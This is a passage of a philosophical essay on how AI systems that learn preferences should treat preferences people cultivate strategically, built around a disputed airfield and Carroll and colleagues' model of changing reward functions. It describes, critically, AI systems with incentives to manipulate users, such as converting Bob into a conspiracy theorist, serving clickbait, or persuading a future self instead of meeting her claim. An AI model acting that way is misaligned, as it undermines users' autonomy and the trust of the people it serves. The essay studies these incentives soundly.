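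Tess's visible temper protects her, but a visible moral AI leaves its user open to exploitation because it must cooperate even with a cheat. The emotions in Winter and colleagues' example worked because each person would defect if the other did, and a moral AI can't do this. Ao and Wu find that letting people refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI can solve the problem. In one equilibrium, everyone then adopts moral AI, both types earn the same, and neither spreads. In other equilibria, the selfish still do better.

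Making the choice of AI slightly harder to see leaves more conditional cooperators in the long run, because people stop adopting moral AI sooner. A small chance that the AI fails to bind its user makes moral AI more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls further. The model is a theoretical argument that visible commitments can change which preferences benefit the people who hold them, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's preferences have changed.

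### What negotiators and debaters come to believe

Experiments with people provide better evidence of purpose, but most of it concerns beliefs rather than preferences. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews earlier studies of bargaining by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others. In one from 1993, 160 people took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a fictitious legal case. Plaintiffs named a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than defendants did, and predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more.

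These people might simply have been haggling. A 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues is more informative because it varied when people learned which side they were on. Partners who knew their sides before reading the case disagreed more than partners who learned them afterward, by about one standard deviation, though a later replication found an effect about half as large. The timing shouldn't have mattered if people were only asking for as much as possible, so knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

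Their predictions about the judge were beliefs about a fact, while their views about a fair settlement were closer to preferences. But those views may have rested on the same biased reading of the case. The bias also doesn't look like a good plan, since Schwardmann and colleagues note that such self-serving views make people less willing to compromise. A negotiator who sincerely believes in an extreme demand may get more from the other side, but may also lose a deal that would have suited both sides.

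Schwardmann and colleagues then tested whether experienced people persuade themselves too. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare, so any difference between the two sides came from the assignment. Just before speaking, debaters gave their views on three things:

| What the researchers measured | Gap between the two sides before the debate |
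|---|---|
| Belief in facts that would help one side | 7 percentage points |
| Confidence that teams on one side would win in other rooms | 6 percentage points |
| Donation to a charity aligned with one side, on a nine-step scale | A tenth of a step, which could be chance |

The first two measures concern beliefs. The third is the closest to a preference, because debaters were deciding how to split real money between a charity connected with the motion and a neutral one. This split barely moved before the debate, though the gap grew to about a quarter of a step afterwards. At the two competitions held in person, the gap was already about that size before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that debaters at the online events paid less attention to this question, which came last and was the most complicated. Even so, 15 minutes of preparation changed debaters' beliefs much more clearly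 than their preferences about what to support.

An hour of hearing both sides hardly reduced the changes in belief, and raising the reward for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on them. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, so believing your own case may be an advantage. But the beliefs changed partly because debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for this when judging the facts, which could happen to someone with no wish to deceive themselves.

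A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence that the prospect of a reward can change a belief. In *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe telling some people that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test. This made them more confident about their own results, even though they had to bet money on their answers. The researchers also changed people's confidence directly and found that confidence made them more persuasive, so the belief could help them earn the money. But misjudging one's own test results is very different from coming to enjoy a cold bedroom.

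Research on financial advice comes closer to showing a change in what people choose. In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues also review, some advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. When they later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick it than advisers without a commission. The study involved only 99 people, and the advisers may have changed their beliefs about how good the investment was rather than their preferences about what an investment should offer. A system that learned from their choices would infer a shift in preference in either case.

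### Values that money can't buy

Some preferences work as commitments because the people who hold them refuse to trade them away. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required conceding something that many participants considered sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Among those who held the value sacred, adding a material benefit such as money increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

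Tess would accept $3 if someone gave her enough money on top, whereas these people found a deal more offensive because of the money. A system that assumed everybody has a price would misread them badly. The study concerns values, not only factual beliefs, and it shows how strongly people can resist bargaining over such values. But the researchers varied only the deals, not what people held sacred, so the results can't show that anyone adopted a value to get better terms. Leaders may well encourage such values for that reason, as in Schelling's account of negotiations, even if the people who hold them have no such plan.

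Institutions can shape tastes without anyone planning it. Samuel Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and other economic arrangements affect what people value as well as what they can buy. They change how people see a situation, which habits succeed, and what parents and schools teach children. Bowles drew on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that parents with more independence at work valued independence more in their children, while closely supervised parents valued obedience more. Parents may be preparing their children for the jobs they expect them to have, or just passing on habits from work, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

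The evidence on beliefs is somewhat stronger. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Di Tella and colleagues, in which it was close to chance which squatters received legal rights to their land. Those who received them became more favourable to markets. Owning property seems to have changed their outlook, but they hadn't adopted that outlook to get the property.

Behaviour that starts as a tactic may also become a habit, as may have happened to the people who trained an AI by rejecting unfair offers. If their preferences also changed, the change may have begun with a deliberate attempt to influence the AI and lasted after they stopped trying.

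Under the third view, a preference is discounted if somebody expected to gain from it. The values of Kohn's children and Tess would count in full, because they may have arisen without anyone planning them, even if they became common only because they benefited the people who held them. Defenders of the fourth view can ask why Tess may keep a temper that spread because it wins better offers, while Ana may not keep a taste she worked for. Defenders of the third view can answer that discounting Ana's taste discourages the next person from taking cold showers, but nobody could have discouraged Tess's ancestors in the same way.

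That answer becomes weaker if AI systems become institutions of the kind Bowles describes. Suppose a household assistant always favors whoever feels most strongly. Children who grow up with it may learn to feel strongly about everything, even though neither they nor their parents planned it.

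## Which self should the system serve?

Unlike children who pick up strong feelings from a household assistant, an adult who trains herself to feel strongly has chosen to do so. A system that learns her preferences therefore has at least two versions of her to consider, the one who chose to change and the one who resulted from the change.

Suppose a county lets an AI system decide what to do with a disused airfield. In June, the system will ask each side to score three plans from 0 to 10, and it will choose the plan with the highest total. Karl speaks for families who need homes. Rosa is campaigning for a nature reserve, though in January she would be fairly happy with half the site. Then she hears how the system works and sets out to make herself hate any compromise. She drops the friends who favour a deal and spends her evenings reading about birds that died out because their reserves were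 too small. By June, the thought of half a reserve keeps her awake, and she would hate it as much as having no reserve.

| | Full reserve | Half and half | All housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa in January | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Rosa in June | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Half and half wins with 14 points under Rosa's January scores, but the full reserve wins with 12 under her June scores. Both sets are honest, so a lie detector would flag neither.

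Five versions of Rosa could have authority here. Suppose all of them would score the full reserve 10 and housing 0. They then differ only in how they score half and half, which wins if Rosa's score for it is above 5.

| Whose preferences the system uses | Score for half and half | Plan it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa in June, who is reporting now | 0 | Full reserve |
| Rosa in January, who chose to change | 7 | Half and half |
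| Rosa in ten years, who lives with the result | 9, if she gets half and grows to love it | Half and half |
| Rosa as she would be if she had never heard of the system | 8, if she had gone on meeting Karl's families | Half and half |
| Rosa as she would want to be on reflection | 7 if she disowns the change, 0 if she stands by it | Either |

### June and the Russian landowner

June's Rosa is sane, sincere and well informed, and she is the only one of the five whom the system can ask. People in her position normally get to decide. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) makes a comparison with a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat. The troops should obey the later order and retreat.

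Defenders of June can also explain away some awkward cases. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that Bill shouldn't send for one. Pettigrew's explanation is that Bill still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them. Brenda, by contrast, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest because she, like Rosa, has really changed.

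The hardest case for June comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

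If the promise was to him, he ought to be able to release her from it. Parfit supposes that she doesn't think he has lost the ability to judge properly, as she might think of a friend who begs for cigarettes after asking her to withhold them. So she can refuse only if the man who is asking is not, in the relevant sense, the man she promised, and Parfit thinks that he may not be. On Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is how strongly their memories, intentions and character connect over time. Where these connections have become weak, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self, much as historians divide Russia into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The middle-aged man then can't release his wife from a promise to the young one, just as nobody can release her from a promise to a dead friend.

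Parfit concludes only that the wife "might plausibly regard herself as not released". The view of identity behind this makes her belief more plausible but does not prove it. In Pettigrew's bolder retelling, Parfit invites us to agree that she should not revoke the document. Parfit also admits that people could abuse this way of talking, like a bank robber who blames this morning's robbery on a past self.

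The case shows that what a person reports now may not always be decisive. But it supports Rosa's January self less than it seems to. The Russian dreaded the change and asked for protection against it, whereas Rosa worked to bring hers about. His wife had made him a promise, and the county's system has promised Rosa nothing. He was also giving away his own inheritance, while Rosa wants land that Karl's families also need.

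### Going back to January

The best argument for using January's scores is that they show how much Rosa minded a compromise before she had any reason to mind it more. If the system always used such scores, she would have had no such reason and would have slept well all spring.

But it would be odd to say this serves January's Rosa. She wanted the full reserve, and she wanted the system to believe what she would tell it in June. A system that gives her half is using her old scores as evidence against her own plan. That may be fair to Karl, but it can't be justified as loyalty to her.

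Going back to earlier preferences also does badly when people change for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept serving those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that learns only from the past gives a user's future selves no weight. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to old preferences made the population worse off. It suggests updating the assistant's picture of the user quickly, but Rosa's plan depends on the assistant doing exactly that.

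### Being glad afterwards

Rosa will live beside the airfield for decades, and in ten years she will know what each plan is like in a way nobody can in June. To serve that later self, the system has to forecast a different Rosa for each plan. Suppose it predicts that with a full reserve she would stay as she is and give it 10. It also predicts that with half, she would be miserable for a year, then grow fond of the ponds and give it 9. Half and half then wins by 16 to 12. If she would stay bitter forever, the full reserve wins. The system would therefore give more to people who recover slowly from disappointment, so Rosa would have a reason to train herself never to recover.

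*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows an AI system to act only in ways that the person later approves, judging the whole course of events by the preferences they end up with. The paper calls this "reflective endorsement", but it requires only this approval, regardless of how the person came to have those preferences.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows why approving of a choice afterwards isn't enough to justify it. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that, if she conceives now, will very probably give her child an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. The fact that she would be glad to have conceived now is no reason to do it.

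Later approval is even weaker evidence when someone else has produced it. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. An AI system that aimed to please the Rosa of ten years from now might find it easier to persuade her to change her mind than to give her any land.

Designers could wait and ask people what they think instead of forecasting it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people to judge a decision when it is made and again once they have seen the consequences. This suits decisions that the system can revise, such as a five-year lease, but doesn't help once families have moved into the houses.

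### If nobody had told her

The system could instead model Rosa as she would have been in June if she had never heard how it worked. Unlike going back to January, this allows for ordinary growth. She might have kept meeting Karl's families and warmed to the idea of sharing the site. This approach also removes the reward for her scheme, which is why it appeals to people who want to filter preferences by what caused them.

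*Moral Change or Noise?* makes a related distinction between legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. One consideration is whether people considered all the information in front of them. Rosa's change might pass that test because she read a great deal, although she chose what to read to get a particular result.

This approach works badly for Gwen, who started going to church to avoid vacuuming and became devout. The system would have to serve a version of her who did not become devout, a person who has never existed.

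### What she would endorse on reflection

People have preferences about their own preferences, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants the drug, wants to stay off it, and also wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. When he gives in, he can truthfully say that something other than himself made him do it. The best argument for serving the reflective self is that it lets people disown some of what they want without anyone else deciding for them.

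By this test, the system should find out what Rosa thinks of her new horror of compromise. If she hates the sleepless nights and wishes she could accept half, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the system can use 7. If she is proud of it, the system should use 0.

But it isn't obvious why a desire about a desire should have more authority than any other. Perhaps Rosa is proud of refusing to compromise and also wishes she weren't the sort of person who takes pride in it. That is a third-order desire, and she could have a fourth-order desire about it. If authority always belongs to the next level up, the system will never find a desire that has it. Frankfurt replies that the series can end without being arbitrary when someone identifies decisively with a desire, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask.

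In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson finds this reply either lame or fatal to the theory. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. If a decisive commitment is what settles the conflict, Rosa could commit directly to a course of action, and the levels would be unnecessary. Watson looks instead to a person's values, meaning the principles and aims they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. The question for Rosa is then whether she judges half a reserve to be wrong or merely can't stand the thought of it.

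That is a better question, but training can change the answer to it too, just as Ana might come to see value in cold, fresh air. The test therefore favours whoever trained most thoroughly. How the system asks could matter as well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values, on the grounds that people often form preferences while reflecting instead of retrieving ones they already had. If so, Rosa might form different preferences in a dialogue that began with the families' living conditions than in one that began with the last lapwing on the runway.

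### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew's own answer is that no single self should decide. Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are all their past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. Leaving out uncertainty, the present self should choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i^a(a)$$

where $U_i^a(a)$ is how much self $i$ values option $a$ in the life where the person chooses it, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1.

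Suppose the county's system did this for Rosa and then added Karl's score. With equal weights on January, June and ten years from now, half and half is worth $(7+0+9)/3$, or about 5.3, to Rosa. Its total with Karl's score is 12.3, just ahead of the full reserve's 12. If June instead had half the weight and the other two a quarter each, half and half would be worth only 4 to her, and the full reserve would win.

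The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on them. He instead offers considerations for choosing them: you might give more weight to a self who made sacrifices that benefit you, one who shares many of your memories and beliefs, or one whose values are close to yours.

The argument for that last consideration is directly relevant to Rosa. Imagine an activist who can fight an oppressive society or learn to like it. If the activist fights, things improve slightly, and all three of the activist's selves would rate the world at 3 instead of 2. If the activist learns to like it, the past and present selves stay at 2 but the future self is happier. With equal weights, learning to like it is the better choice as soon as the future self would rate the world above 5. Pettigrew finds some conclusions of this kind monstrous, and so suggests giving less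 weight to selves whose values are far from one's own. A future self then can't determine the choice just by wanting something more intensely, because its weight falls as its preferences become more extreme.

Weighting selves by how close their values are favours whichever self sets the weights. It would give Karl the defence he needs if Rosa's January self set them, but in June the values of that moderate self are the distant ones. The designers therefore still have to choose which date's self sets the weights.

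Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises a different problem. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, which he knows he won't want to do when he retires. Weighting by closeness favours signing up. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend that tenth on quirky portraits but knows that she will later prefer charity. Closeness now favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate a rule that gives better values more weight, but the decision then depends on a moral judgement that the formula doesn't supply.

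### Eight definitions of alignment

Choosing which date's preferences to serve is also a problem when an AI system causes the preferences to change. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* considers an AI that adds up the preferences of everyone who will ever live in the future it creates, and so might replace us with people who are easier to please. An AI that counts only the people alive when it makes a decision has a reason to rewrite its own goals so that it serves today's preferences for ever.

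Carroll and colleagues formalize this. An ordinary model of a decision-making AI has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set $\Theta$ of possible cognitive states for the person. At each step $t$, the AI's action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ can change both the world and the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so different selves can score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every self the person could become.

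In an ambiguous problem, someone has to choose which self's scores count. One option is to judge each step by the self who experiences it, which means maximising $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Another is to judge every step by the first self, which means replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of alignment. Two of their examples recur in the table. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, which they adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

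| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | The AI converts Bob, because his later ratings repay the early loss |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | The AI may do anything that leaves the last self pleased, and converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | The AI keeps a converted Bob converted, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
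| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had if the AI did nothing | The AI can't help people to improve on those selves, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each step, but the AI must leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The self at each step, with no planning ahead | The AI still serves clickbait, and is less capable |
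| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Someone has to pick the values, and the AI may still push people away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Real-time reward can make it optimal for an AI to influence people. Suppose the AI can irreversibly change someone's cognitive state, and the ratings it can earn afterwards are higher on average than any it could earn before. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will then always make the change. A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait raises ratings at first but destroys trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it.

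An AI that serves the first self can still have a reason to change someone. Derek's first self rates a life as a poet highly, so the AI encourages him to write, and it keeps encouraging him even while his new self rates every step at −10.

The last definition in the table tries to allow only influence that nobody could object to. A way of acting $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

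where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that self $\theta$ expects and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. ParetoUD picks a way of acting that meets this condition and that no other one meeting it improves on. No self ends up worse off than without the AI, but one stubborn self can block everything. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the AI has to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics can't show which changes are legitimate. If Bob's example keeps the same numbers but has a different story, the AI's influence can look desirable. They conclude that designers must either accept systems that often do nothing or make hard judgements about acceptable influence.

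The model fits Rosa's case imperfectly because it measures influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and Rosa trained herself before the AI did anything. If the designers set the model's starting point in June, her trained self counts as the "first" self and the model records no influence.

All five versions of Rosa like the full reserve best, so if the airfield were hers, the system wouldn't need to choose between them. The choice matters only because Karl wants the land too, and the system uses her dislike of half and half to decide how much he should give up.

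Giving everyone a veto would make this worse. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to groups, so suppose the county rejects any plan that either side likes less than leaving the airfield derelict, which is worth 3 to Rosa and 1 to Karl. In January, both the full reserve and half and half pass. In June, only the full reserve does. Because the rule protects every self from harm, it rewards Rosa for developing preferences that make more plans count as harming her.

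### Her good and her claim

Rosa's case therefore raises two questions: which plan would be good for her, and how much she may ask Karl's families to give up for it.

If we consider only Rosa's own good, there is a strong case for serving her June preferences. Half a reserve would make her miserable now, even though she wouldn't have minded it in January. Her later selves matter too, since she may recover. Pettigrew's method of weighing selves against one another makes sense here because the gains and losses all fall within one life. Parfit observes that when our actions affect only one person, most of us just want the most good for them overall, and don't worry about distributing it fairly across different times in their life. When our actions affect several people, many of us think fairness matters as well. So even a perfect average of Rosa's selves would show only what was best for her,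 not what Karl's families owed her.

Parfit's own theory makes this boundary less sharp. If a person's connections to their later selves can be weak, fairness may apply between selves too, and January's Rosa may have wronged June's by giving her a horror she can't shake off. But this doesn't seem to strengthen June's claim to the land. If January and June are one person, Rosa knowingly brought the distress on herself. If they are two, June is in the same position as Leo, the boy whose parents raised him to care only about the organ. She is innocent of the scheme, but her complaint is against January. Karl had no part in the scheme either, and it is hard to see why his families should compensate her.

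Serving Rosa as she is in June supports the view that a strategic preference is the person's own. It also suits people who want systems to learn from behaviour that involves hardship, since Rosa really is losing sleep. Using her January scores, or the scores she would have given had she never heard of the system, supports discounting preferences that people acquire to gain an advantage. Serving her reflective self supports discounting the changed preference if she disowns it, and treating it as her own if she doesn't. Serving the self who lives with the result gives some support to learning from behaviour, provided the system can wait to see how she behaves and doesn't shape her in the meantime.

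All five versions of Rosa have the same favourite plan, so mechanism designers can partly avoid choosing which version to serve by tossing a coin between her favourite and Karl's. But the coin toss could never select half and half, just as Ann and Bob's could never select Madeira.

The view that claims shouldn't rest on strength of preference answers the second question but not the first. Suppose the county gives each side control of half the site. Rosa's horror then gets her no extra land. The county can still take her feelings seriously where that does little harm to Karl's interests, for instance by letting her choose the half with the ponds. If her distress became an illness, she would have a claim to treatment, but that would not give her a claim to the runway. This view would also protect her if she had trained herself to be content with a single pond, because she would still be entitled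 to half the site.

This doesn't explain why half is the fair share. Karl could argue that homes are more urgent than birds, and Rosa could argue that the houses can be built elsewhere while the lapwings can't move. The county would have to judge those reasons on their merits, and none of the five Rosas could settle the matter by telling the county how she feels.
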